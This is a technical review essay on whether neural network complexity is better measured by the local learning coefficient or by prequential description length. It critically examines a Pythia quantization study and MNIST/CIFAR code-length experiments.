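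## Pythia language models: compressibility against the learning coefficient

One way to test the learning coefficient in large networks is to measure how much compression their trained weights tolerate. Urdshals and colleagues did this in 2025 with Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at training steps from 2,000 to 90,000. For each saved copy, or checkpoint, they compared how much compression it tolerated with its estimated local learning coefficient (LLC). Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

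### Rounding every weight

Their main method is quantization, which replaces each weight with the nearest of n_q − 1 evenly spaced values, where n_q is a whole number. The values span a range centred on zero, and weights outside the range move to its nearer end. With n_q = 16, each weight takes one of 15 values and fits into 4 bits. For each n_q, the researchers searched for the range that gave the lowest loss after quantization.

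As n_q falls, the loss rises slowly at first and then steeply, with a bend at about 0.5 nats per token above the original loss. Urdshals and colleagues therefore chose 0.5 as their tolerance. The critical n_q is the smallest n_q that keeps the rise in loss within this tolerance, so a higher critical n_q means a less compressible model. A rise of 0.5 nats per token is substantial, since it lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 39 per cent.

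### From volume to bits per weight

The two-part code in the same paper names distributions from a specially built list, whereas quantization rounds each weight separately. To connect quantization with λ, Urdshals and colleagues give a less formal argument:

1. Let K(w) be the loss at w minus the loss at the trained weights w*, which the argument takes to be a local minimum. By the volume law, the weights near w* with K ≤ ε fill a volume of about ε^λ, ignoring a constant factor and the multiplicity correction.
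2. A grid with spacing h divides the d-dimensional parameter space into cells of volume h^d.
3. If the whole cell around w* lies inside the near-optimal region, rounding cannot raise the loss by more than ε. The cell's volume is then at most the region's, so h^d ≤ ε^λ.
4. The coarsest spacing allowed by this inequality is h = ε^(λ/d). The number of values per weight grows like 1/h, so the number of bits per weight is

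b = log₂(1/h) = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

For a regular model with ε = 1/n, this gives the familiar spacing of 1/√n.

The third step works in only one direction, because a cell that fits inside the near-optimal region has a smaller volume, but a cell with a smaller volume may not fit. For the model N(w₁,1) with an unused second parameter w₂ and a tolerance of one in a million, the region is a strip 0.0028 wide and 2 long. A square cell of the same area has sides of 0.075, so it is 27 times as wide as the strip. Matching the areas gives 4.7 bits per weight, but a cell that fits needs 9.5, because a uniform grid gives w₂ the same precision as w₁.

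If the grid's position is random, the average number of grid points inside the region is exactly the region's volume divided by the cell's, so when the volumes are equal, the region contains one grid point on average. But that point may be far from w*, and rounding each weight to its nearest value can miss it. In the strip example, nearest-value rounding succeeds about once in 27 tries. The formula therefore gives only a lower limit on the number of bits needed to guarantee that the cell fits, and ordinary quantization may behave quite differently.

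### Estimating λ by sampling near the trained weights

The LLC estimate measures how much the loss rises when a sampler moves the weights around w*:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*))

The average is over weight vectors drawn with a density proportional to

exp(−nβ Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favours weights with low loss, as in WBIC, and the second pulls the samples towards w*. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ = 30 and γ = 300 and used text windows of 2,048 tokens. They sampled with a form of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight. They ran four chains per checkpoint, and each chain had 200 steps for the smaller models and 100 for those with at least a billion weights. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor.

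These settings are far from Watanabe's β = 1/log n, under which nβ = 30 would correspond to only about 150 observations. Urdshals and colleagues say they could not get stable estimates with the theoretical setting. According to Cullen and colleagues, a larger nβ keeps the samples closer to w* and reduces bias, but increases random error because the sampler moves less. If nβ is too small, the sampler may cross into another basin, and the estimate is no longer local.

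Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. The general exact method requires finding the coordinates from Hironaka's theorem, which is intractable for a network of this size. Exact formulas exist for a few families, including deep linear networks (linear networks with any number of layers), but not for transformers.

The estimated learning coefficients for Pythia are in the hundreds, although the models have millions to billions of weights. Urdshals and colleagues call these values unrealistic. With λ = 300 and a billion text windows, λ log₂ n is about 9,000 bits, or roughly one kilobyte, which is implausibly little for everything a language model has learned from its training text.

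The estimates also imply that the sampler damages the model. Since λ̂ is 30 times the average rise in loss, an estimate of 100 means that loss rises by an average of 3.3 nats per token in the sampled networks, more than six times the quantization tolerance. An estimate of 300 means a rise of 10 nats, and uniform guessing over Pythia's vocabulary has a total loss of 10.8 nats. So the estimates measure how the network responds to severe damage, but the definition of λ concerns vanishingly small rises in loss.

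### What the compression experiments found

Within each model, the critical n_q rose with the estimated LLC. Linear fits gave an R² of about 0.98 or higher over large ranges of checkpoints. Both quantities mostly rose during training, so later checkpoints were harder to compress.

Urdshals and colleagues excluded all checkpoints after step 90,000 from their linear fits because the original training runs appeared unstable there. For the 14-million- and 70-million-parameter models, they also dropped step 90,000, where their quantization procedure failed. Their plots show further checkpoints that they left out of the fits. They describe the results as ranges of checkpoints with a linear relation, which suggests that they chose the ranges partly for their linearity. An R² calculated after such a choice overstates how well a line describes the whole of training.

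They repeated the comparison with other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights:

| Method | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization over the full range | Extend the grid to the largest weight instead of searching for the best range | Critical n_q still rises with the LLC, but the linear fits are worse |
| Factorization | Replace weight matrices in selected layers with products of smaller ones | Models with a higher LLC mostly have to keep more parameters, but the curve for the 6.9-billion model flattens late in training |
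| Relative noise | Add random noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerance mostly falls as the LLC rises |
| Absolute noise | Add noise of the same size to every weight | No simple relation |
| Pruning | Remove random attention heads, then retrain for 1,000 steps | Loss curves too irregular for a comparison with the LLC |

The results for factorization and relative noise broadly support the quantization result. These methods disturb the weights in different ways, so the relation is unlikely to be an artifact of one rounding scheme. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that the results for absolute noise were more complicated because the typical size of the weights changes during training. The flattening for factorization late in training may have a separate cause, because the largest model's loss curve then bends at a rise of 1 to 1.5 nats, well above the tolerance of 0.5.

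### Does the straight line confirm the formula?

Under the formula, the number of bits, log₂ n_q, is linear in λ, so n_q grows exponentially with λ. But Urdshals and colleagues plot n_q itself against the estimated LLC and describe the straight line as the expected result.

A line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. If n_q follows an exact exponential and triples between the first and last checkpoints, a straight line fitted at evenly spaced values of λ still has an R² of 0.98. The reported fits could therefore be compatible with the formula, but they are not evidence for it over a linear law. A better test would be to fit log n_q as well and compare the errors.

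A bigger problem is that the predicted effect is far too small. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. Since λ is at most d/2, the formula never predicts more than half a bit. The coarsest grid in the experiment, with n_q = 4, has three permitted values and takes 1.6 bits per weight, so no possible value of λ can make the formula match the measured bits. The gap is much wider at the estimated values of λ, where raising λ by 100 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model should add only about 0.00000001 bits per weight.

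The missing bits must come from something the formula leaves out, and the constant factor in the volume law is an obvious candidate. If the volume is c·ε^λ, the full expression contains an extra −(log₂ c)/d bits per weight. For a fixed model, this term becomes unimportant as ε goes to zero, but at ε = 0.5 it can be larger than the λ term. In a regular model, for example, making every curvature four times as large adds one bit per weight but leaves λ at d/2.

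A tolerance of 0.5 is also far too large for the volume law to be reliable. The 1/n rule for two-part codes would give this tolerance for a data set of two observations. The formula gives zero bits per weight at a tolerance of 1 and a negative number above 1. Urdshals and colleagues found similar curves for other tolerances, so the upward trend does not depend on the exact choice. Testing the formula would instead require measuring how the critical n_q changes as the tolerance becomes much smaller.

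The correlation could also arise because the LLC and critical n_q both rise steadily during training, even if neither affects the other. The plots of critical n_q against training step look much like those against the LLC, which fits this explanation. Showing that the LLC adds information would require predicting compressibility from the training step and the loss, then checking whether adding the LLC improves the prediction.

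In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) show how much a correlation across training checkpoints can shrink after adjusting for other variables. They studied Pythia-1B on a task of predicting the correct closing bracket. For each attention head and feedforward block, they compared the trace of its Fisher matrix with the effect of removing the component, across all 154 released checkpoints. The median rank correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.15 after they adjusted for loss, weight size and training step. Changes between neighbouring checkpoints still correlated at 0.51 after a similar adjustment, so the relation was not only a shared trend. Applying the same two tests to Pythia's critical n_q and LLC would be straightforward.

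### Does the estimate count directions or measure curvature?

For a quadratic loss, one can calculate what the LLC estimator measures. If the sampler reaches its intended distribution, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · μ / (μ + γ/(nβ))

to the estimate. The true λ counts ½ for every direction with positive curvature, however small. With γ = 300 and nβ = 30, γ/(nβ) is 10, so a direction with curvature 10 contributes only ¼ and one with curvature 0.1 contributes 0.005. This could explain how a model with billions of weights can have an estimate in the hundreds.

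When most curvatures are well below 10, the LLC estimate is about one twentieth of the trace of the Hessian. If the permitted values are Δ apart and the rounding errors are small and independent, rounding raises the loss on average by Δ²/24 times the same trace. A higher trace therefore raises both the LLC estimate and the critical n_q, even if the number of free directions stays the same.

In this approximation, n_q grows like the square root of the estimate. A straight line also fits this curve well, with an R² of 0.99 over a fourfold range of the estimate. So the published fits cannot separate an effect of degeneracy from one of curvature, the distinction that led Urdshals and colleagues to replace the classical theory.

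For small absolute noise, loss rises in proportion to the trace of the Hessian in the original weights. If that trace determined the LLC estimate, tolerance for absolute noise should fall steadily as the estimate rises. Urdshals and colleagues found no such simple relation in their noise experiments, which counts against the simplest curvature explanation. A trace measured for relative changes in the weights could still explain the results for relative noise and for quantization, whose range adapts to the weights. Comparing both traces with the LLC as predictors of the critical n_q would help settle the question, but the paper does not report this comparison.

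### Later checks of LLC estimates

The best support for the estimator comes from networks whose learning coefficients are known. *From Global to Local* tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. The most accurate was SGLD with RMSProp, which adapts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradient. Urdshals and colleagues used a sampler of this type. But the benchmark started from weights that fit the true function exactly, and transformers have other kinds of degeneracy. The samplers also lack a convergence guarantee, because the standard proofs assume that gradients do not grow too fast, which is false even for deep linear networks.

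Calibration is harder without known answers. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that it is then hard to tell whether the chains have converged, and that choosing their settings takes a lot of work. The paper focuses on exact calculation for two-parameter models, so it cannot supply reference values for a language model.

Ji and colleagues measured how far SGLD moves the weights of Pythia-1B. They defined a region where the model's predictions barely change, requiring a divergence of at most 0.02 nats on the bracket task, among other limits. They then ran chains with standard settings on the full model and five of its components at four checkpoints. No chain ended inside the region. At the smaller step size, the median chain moved the weights by about three times their typical size, and 21 to 24 of the 24 estimates in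 each setting were negative, though a true learning coefficient cannot be negative.

Pulling the chains more strongly towards the trained weights did not solve the problem. Keeping them inside the region required γ of about 700,000, thousands of times larger than the standard 100. At that strength the loss has almost no influence on the samples, which follow the Gaussian term around w*.

These results do not refute the Pythia compression study. Ji and colleagues used a sampler without adaptive steps, text that was much less varied, and different values of nβ and γ. Urdshals and colleagues obtained positive estimates. The concern about distance still applies, however. With γ = 300, a weight that does not affect the loss can eventually move by about 0.06, more than twice the typical weight size implied by Ji and colleagues' figures for Pythia-1B. The large rises in loss calculated above also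 suggest that the samples leave the region where predictions stay the same.

Ji and colleagues also calculated what the estimator would give at different resolutions if the loss were exactly quadratic. Each tenfold increase in resolution multiplied the count of constrained directions by about four between two of their settings, and by seven to eight at still finer resolutions. The count never levelled off at a value that could be called λ. Urdshals and colleagues note that Chen and Murfet had already proved in 2025 that temperature acts as a resolution setting. An LLC estimate for a language model therefore needs to be reported with its settings.

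The estimate may also be wrong because the formula assumes that w* is a local minimum, while most Pythia checkpoints come from the middle of training. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates the effect of a nonzero gradient. If the loss is locally linear with gradient g, the estimate is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With the Pythia settings this is −3‖g‖², which is small compared with an estimate in the hundreds unless ‖g‖ is much larger than 1.

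Cai follows Imai in using the variance of the loss, which avoids the dependence on a minimum. Cai then subtracts the part of that variance that comes from evaluating the loss on random batches. In small networks trained on MNIST, this noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance at one checkpoint. The corrected curve fell early in training and rose late in 19 of 20 combinations of network and sampling radius. So a pattern over training can be stable even when the absolute values depend on the settings.

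There is also indirect evidence that local sampling gives useful information. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, treat the approach as validated and apply it to a transformer with 15 million weights that learns to generate grids in which occupied cells form a path from bottom to top. Samples near the trained weights suggested that grids with a lower occupation probability would make the task easier to learn, and retraining on more such grids confirmed this. The experiment supports comparisons made with fixed settings, but it does not check any value of λ.

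### Compressed size as a measure of complexity

Compressed weights can serve as the first part of a two-part code, so any working compression scheme gives an upper bound on description length, whether or not the model is regular. This bound can be very loose. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, even the coarsest grid takes about 11 billion bits, over a million times the 9,000 bits suggested by λ = 300. Neither figure gives the length of the shortest description.

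The best tolerance also depends on how much data the sender wants to encode. Suppose the sender uses the 6.9-billion-parameter model to encode 100 billion tokens. A rise of 0.5 nats per token adds 72 billion bits to the encoded data, or more than 10 bits per weight. Using one more bit per weight shortens the total description if it lowers the loss by more than 0.05 nats per token. A tolerance of 0.5 can show which checkpoints withstand coarse rounding, but would be a poor choice for minimising the total description length.

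The study shows that compressibility changes during training while the parameter count stays fixed, so the parameter count alone cannot determine how much precision a trained network needs. The LLC estimate follows the change closely over many checkpoints. However, curvature could cause a similar change in a regular model. The experiments therefore support compressed size as a practical measure for comparing checkpoints of one model, but they do not show that degeneracy causes the differences or that λ log n accounts for most of a language model's description length.

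## Image classifiers coded by prediction: description lengths that do not need regularity

A defender of description length can accept every failure of the parameter count described so far, because the MDL principle is to find the shortest code for the data, and only the formula (d/2) log n requires a regular model. Grünwald himself warns that his standard version of MDL covers models that satisfy certain regularity conditions, and that the ideas have to be extended for other models.

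A further defence starts from Rissanen's refusal to assume that any distribution had generated the data. The learning coefficient λ is defined only relative to a true distribution, which nobody knows for photographs, but anyone can count the bits that a code uses on a given set of photographs. Grünwald also describes the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples, not a claim that simple models are more likely to be true, so evidence that the world is complicated does not refute it.

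The reply is correct, but it needs a code that gives short lengths for large networks. Figures below without a named source are the author's calculations.

### Sending data without sending parameters

In a prequential code (from "predictive" and "sequential"), the sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and the same training procedure. The sender encodes the first observation using the model's prediction. Once the receiver has decoded it, both train on it and use their identical updated models for the second observation, and so on. The total code length is the sum of the model's losses on each observation, measured before it trains on that observation.

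Suppose a sender and receiver code the coin tosses heads, heads, tails, heads by both predicting heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), a rule due to Laplace. The four outcomes then have probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5, and take 1, 0.58, 2 and 0.74 bits, or 4.32 bits in total. A code that uses the best-fitting probability of heads in hindsight, 3/4, takes 3.25 bits. The difference, 1.08 bits, is the regret of Laplace's rule on these tosses. For 1,000 tosses with 200 heads, the regret is 4.98 bits, which matches ½ log₂ 1,000 to two decimal places, although the sender never rounded or transmitted a parameter.

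The code length depends on the prediction rule. If the predicted probability of heads had been the fraction of heads so far, tails would have had probability zero after two heads, and encoding the third toss, which was tails, would have taken infinitely many bits. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) allows any estimator that seems reasonable and says that a cleverly chosen one should give small regret.

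### Why the errors add up to λ log n

If the predictions are Bayesian averages, the prequential length is exactly the free energy, because the probability of a sequence is the product of each member's probability given the members before it. Laplace's rule is the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior, so the Bayesian code also takes 4.32 bits for the four tosses.

The expected excess loss on the next observation is therefore the step by which the average free energy grows, minus the loss of the true distribution. Murfet and colleagues derive from this that the excess after i observations is about λ/i. Adding these terms gives

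λ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ λ log n

The parameter count d appears only when λ = d/2, as in a regular model. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Generalization Error in Multinomial Mixtures* (2022) includes the multiplicity m, which makes the excess λ/i − (m−1)/(i log i). Summed over i, the second term gives the usual log log n correction.

The link between prediction error and free energy holds for any model, but deriving the rate λ/i requires Watanabe's theory. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) points out that this theory does not apply directly to ReLU networks.

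Trained networks are not Bayesian averages either, and this can change the coefficient of 1/i. In the linear network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, the least-squares fit can be any 3 × 3 matrix. If the true function is zero, the expected excess of this fit is 4.5/i, compared with about 3.5/i for the Bayesian average. A singular model's low λ helps a learner that averages over weights, but a learner that picks the best fit may get little of the benefit.

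Grünwald and de Rooij, in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, found that even for regular models, prequential codes based on the best fit behave differently from Bayesian and two-part codes when the model is wrong. If one codes data of variance 4 with the model N(w,1), predicting each observation from the mean of the earlier ones, the excess code length is 2 log n, four times the Bayesian ½ log n. If the data have variance 1/4, the excess is a quarter of the Bayesian figure.

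### The labels of 60,000 digits in 4,100 bits

Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier measured such lengths for image classifiers in 2018, in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. The receiver already has the images and needs only the labels. Blier and Ollivier used the 60,000 training images of MNIST and the 50,000 of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

They retrained only when the number of labels sent had doubled, rather than after every label. On MNIST, they sent the first eight labels with a uniform code, trained a network on those, and used it to encode the next eight. They trained the last network on 32,768 labels and used it to encode the remaining 27,232.

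For comparison, they also computed variational code lengths by fitting a separate Gaussian distribution to each weight. These lengths are upper bounds on the Bayesian code length.

| Code | MNIST, thousand bits | CIFAR-10, thousand bits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over ten classes | 199 | 166 |
| Weights as 32-bit numbers | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
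| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 34.6 |

The two rows for transmitted weights use other researchers' networks and leave out the description length of the labels given the weights. Elsewhere in the paper, the variational figure for MNIST is 24.1.

The best network for MNIST had eight convolutional layers. With the usual 3 × 3 filters, those layers alone have about 1.2 million weights, and the BIC penalty for them would be 9.3 million bits. The measured description length, which includes every prediction error, is more than 2,000 times smaller.

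Large networks predict badly when they have seen only a few examples, and this lengthens the prequential code. On CIFAR-10, the best network encoded each new label in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but its total code length didn't fall below the uniform code's until 5,000. In the switching code, the sender specifies the best of several models for each block of labels. This adds a negligible number of bits, and it shortened the code by 10,700 bits overall.

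Blier and Ollivier concluded that the number of parameters is no obstacle to compression, and that their results vindicate Solomonoff's approach. They also recognized that the half-log-n formula could not have predicted their figures. The formula assumes, among other things, that the model is identifiable and contains the true distribution, and they note that deep networks usually satisfy none of its assumptions.

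They could not explain why the variational code did so much worse, even though it is trained to minimise code length. They suggested imperfect optimisation or a poor approximation to the posterior as possible reasons, and added that the exact Bayesian code might be longer than the prequential one. Degeneracy makes a poor approximation plausible, because independent Gaussians cannot match the shape of a curved set of equivalent weights, such as ab = 1.

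These experiments refute the claim that networks with millions of weights must have long descriptions, but they do not explain why the networks generalise. Blier and Ollivier say that the code is short because each network makes good predictions of labels it has not trained on. Using the short code to explain those predictions would therefore be circular.

The description lengths also depend on the whole learning procedure. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, shortened them by large margins by training continuously and replaying earlier examples. According to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024), a full description length would also include the length of a program containing the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser and its settings, which should not be ignored when comparing very different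 approaches.

### Regret as a description of the trained weights

At the end of a prequential message, the receiver has both the labels and the trained weights. Blier and Ollivier interpret the length of this message minus the code length of the labels given the final weights as the description length of the weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that both lengths are only upper bounds on the shortest programs, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the description length of the weights. For example, if the true lengths are 100 and 40 bits and the bounds are 105 and 70, subtraction gives 35 bits for something that takes about 60.

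Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a precise version of this for a different kind of description length. The regret R is the prequential length minus the loss of the final network, with trained weights θ, on the labels Y of its training images X.

Their description length depends on a distribution called T(θ|X). To sample from it, one would keep the images fixed, draw fresh labels from the true distribution of labels given images, and rerun the same training. Weight vectors that often result from this have short codewords. If training has no randomness of its own, the description length of θ is −log T(θ|X). Otherwise the receiver can recover the random bits used in training, and the expected net length is I(Y;θ|X), the information that the weights carry about the labels beyond what the images already give. The theorem is

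E[R] ≥ I(Y;θ|X) + E[KL(P‖Q)]

where P is the true distribution of the labels given the images and Q is the prequential one.

The theorem assumes that the trained network gives its training labels at least as high a probability as they would get from an observer who knew the images, the weights and the training procedure. Yang and colleagues cannot check this condition directly, but they expect it to hold when the network nearly fits its data and many label sequences lead to the same weights. It fails if the network underfits, or if the weights practically identify the labels.

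There is reason to doubt that the condition holds. Changing one label changes at least one gradient, and the weights can hold millions of bits, while 15,000 CIFAR-10 labels take at most 50,000 bits. Two different label sequences would therefore seldom produce exactly the same weights. If the weights do identify the labels, the observer is certain of them, and a network that gives them a probability even slightly below 1 violates the condition.

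A slightly weaker conclusion holds without this condition. The information the weights carry about the labels, I(Y;θ|X), is at most the entropy of the labels given the images. That entropy is at most the expected prequential length, which is the expected regret plus the final training loss. This loss is small for a network that nearly fits its data.

But the same argument shows that the theorem reveals little about the network. If each image leaves 0.05 bits of uncertainty about its label, the description length for 15,000 images is at most 750 bits, whatever the size of the network. If each image determines its label, the description length is zero, however complicated the learned function is. The theorem also doesn't require the prequential code, because replacing it with any other code for the labels, even the uniform one, changes both sides of the inequality by the same amount.

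### Guarantees from a list fixed in advance

To get from description length to test error, one normally uses an Occam-style bound. Suppose someone fixes a list of classifiers, with a codeword for each, before seeing any data. A classifier with error rate q labels n independent examples correctly with probability (1−q)ⁿ. Allow each classifier a failure probability of δ·2^(−L), where L is the length of its codeword in bits. For a prefix code these probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, every listed classifier that fits all n examples has an error rate of at most

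(L log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n

A codeword of 1,000 bits and 60,000 examples give a limit of 1.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

Cosma Shalizi's *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) argues that the guarantee comes from considering few rules, not from their being simple. Shalizi numbers all possible classification rules and keeps only those whose serial number is m^(m^m) for a prime m up to n, the number of training examples. For n = 1,000, that leaves 168 rules. If one of them fits all 1,000 examples, it very probably has a low error rate, because the chance that any of the 168 with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would fit them all is below 0.8 per cent. Most of these rules are nevertheless extremely long programs. For m = 7, the serial number has 2.3 million binary digits.

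Eight bits are enough to name any of the 168 rules in a code designed for this list. The bound holds for every code fixed in advance, but each code makes different classifiers short. Grünwald answers the charge that the choice of code is arbitrary by arguing that refined MDL prescribes one code for each model. For singular models, that code, normalised maximum likelihood, loses the shorter descriptions near singular points. Shalizi's argument leaves the bound intact, but a short description does not in itself show that a rule is simple in any other sense.

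### A bound that permits every test error

Yang and colleagues combine their theorem with a bound of this kind by Avrim Blum and John Langford, which applies to a fixed collection of examples split at random into m training and n test examples. The list of descriptions must not depend on the split. But T(θ|X) depends on which images are in the training set, so Yang and colleagues include the split in each description, along with the weights. With 15,000 training and 10,000 test images, describing the split takes about 24,300 bits.

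This penalty makes the bound vacuous. Suppose there are two training and two test examples, and the network gets both training labels right and both test labels wrong. A random split puts the two errors in the test set with probability 1/6. The bound excludes only outcomes with a probability below δ/12, or below a smaller threshold if the regret is positive, so it never excludes this one. The same calculation shows that the bound allows a test error of 100 per cent for any m and n, whatever the regret. The version for random training, which bounds the average error over training runs, is vacuous for the same reason.

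Some other codes do give useful guarantees. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses prequential coding in a bound for language models. However, counting parameters gave a tighter limit on the Pythia models' information content, and is estimated to do so for models of up to 30 billion parameters.

### Correlations above 0.9

Without a working bound, the evidence linking regret to test error is experimental. Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the depth, weight decay, batch size and random seed. They divided each subset into up to 40 blocks, the first containing 100 images. Among networks with a training accuracy above 85 per cent, the Pearson correlation between regret and the generalisation gap was 0.92, both for loss and for classification errors. For an estimate of the information that the weights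 hold about the training set, the correlation was only 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for errors. The best competing measure, which adds information in the network's internal representations, had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, training 99 networks on all 50,000 images again gave correlations of 0.9 or higher. Three networks had negative regret, which cannot bound a description length. All three fit less than a quarter of their training labels.

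The correlations are strong, but much of the agreement comes from how the two quantities are defined. The generalisation gap in loss is the test loss minus the final training loss. Regret per image is the average loss on images before training on them, minus the same final training loss. The last CIFAR-10 block holds about 12 per cent of the images, and the network that encodes it has trained on all the others, so its loss there is close to an ordinary test loss. A fairer test would compare how well regret and the loss on this last block alone each predict the gap. If regret does no better, the correlations show only that the loss on some held-out images predicts the loss on others.

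### Shorter codes for larger networks

One experiment does support the older intuition. Bornschein and colleagues combined three MNIST digits as the red, green and blue channels of one image and labeled each image by its red digit. After training on 100,000 images, networks given one, two or three channels did about equally well on held-out data. The prequential code was about 300 nats shorter for the network given only the red channel, so a Bayesian comparison would overwhelmingly favor it.

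This advantage does not scale with the parameter count. A second irrelevant channel adds as many input weights as the first, but the code was about 300 nats longer whether there were one or two extra channels. Nearly all of the difference arose in the first 2,000 images, while the larger networks were learning to ignore the extra channels. After that the difference stayed almost constant, whereas a BIC penalty would have kept growing with log n.

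Results on language models directly contradict the use of parameter count as a measure of description length. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Requential Coding* that a prequential code spends bits on the randomness of its data even after the model has stopped learning. Their code describes a network without describing any particular data set. A "student" network proposes training examples drawn from its own predictions, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. A "teacher" network selects one, and the sender transmits only the index of the chosen proposal. The number of bits sent at each step is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student, so it is small when their predictions are already similar. The receiver repeats the training to obtain the same student.

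Qiu and colleagues found that, at equal loss, larger models and larger ensembles had much shorter codes, despite having more parameters. These code lengths also give non-trivial guarantees for language models with billions of weights. They calculated the lengths without transmitting the networks, because encoding can be prohibitively slow.

Coding by prediction gives networks valid code lengths far below their parameter counts, and measuring them does not require a Fisher matrix. In the comparison at equal loss, more parameters went with a shorter description, contrary to the rule that fewer parameters mean a shorter one. It remains open whether the networks learn compact rules, because a learner can also achieve a short code by starting with suitable assumptions. For example, the 4,100 bits for MNIST do not include the convolutional architecture, which researchers had already developed for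 images.
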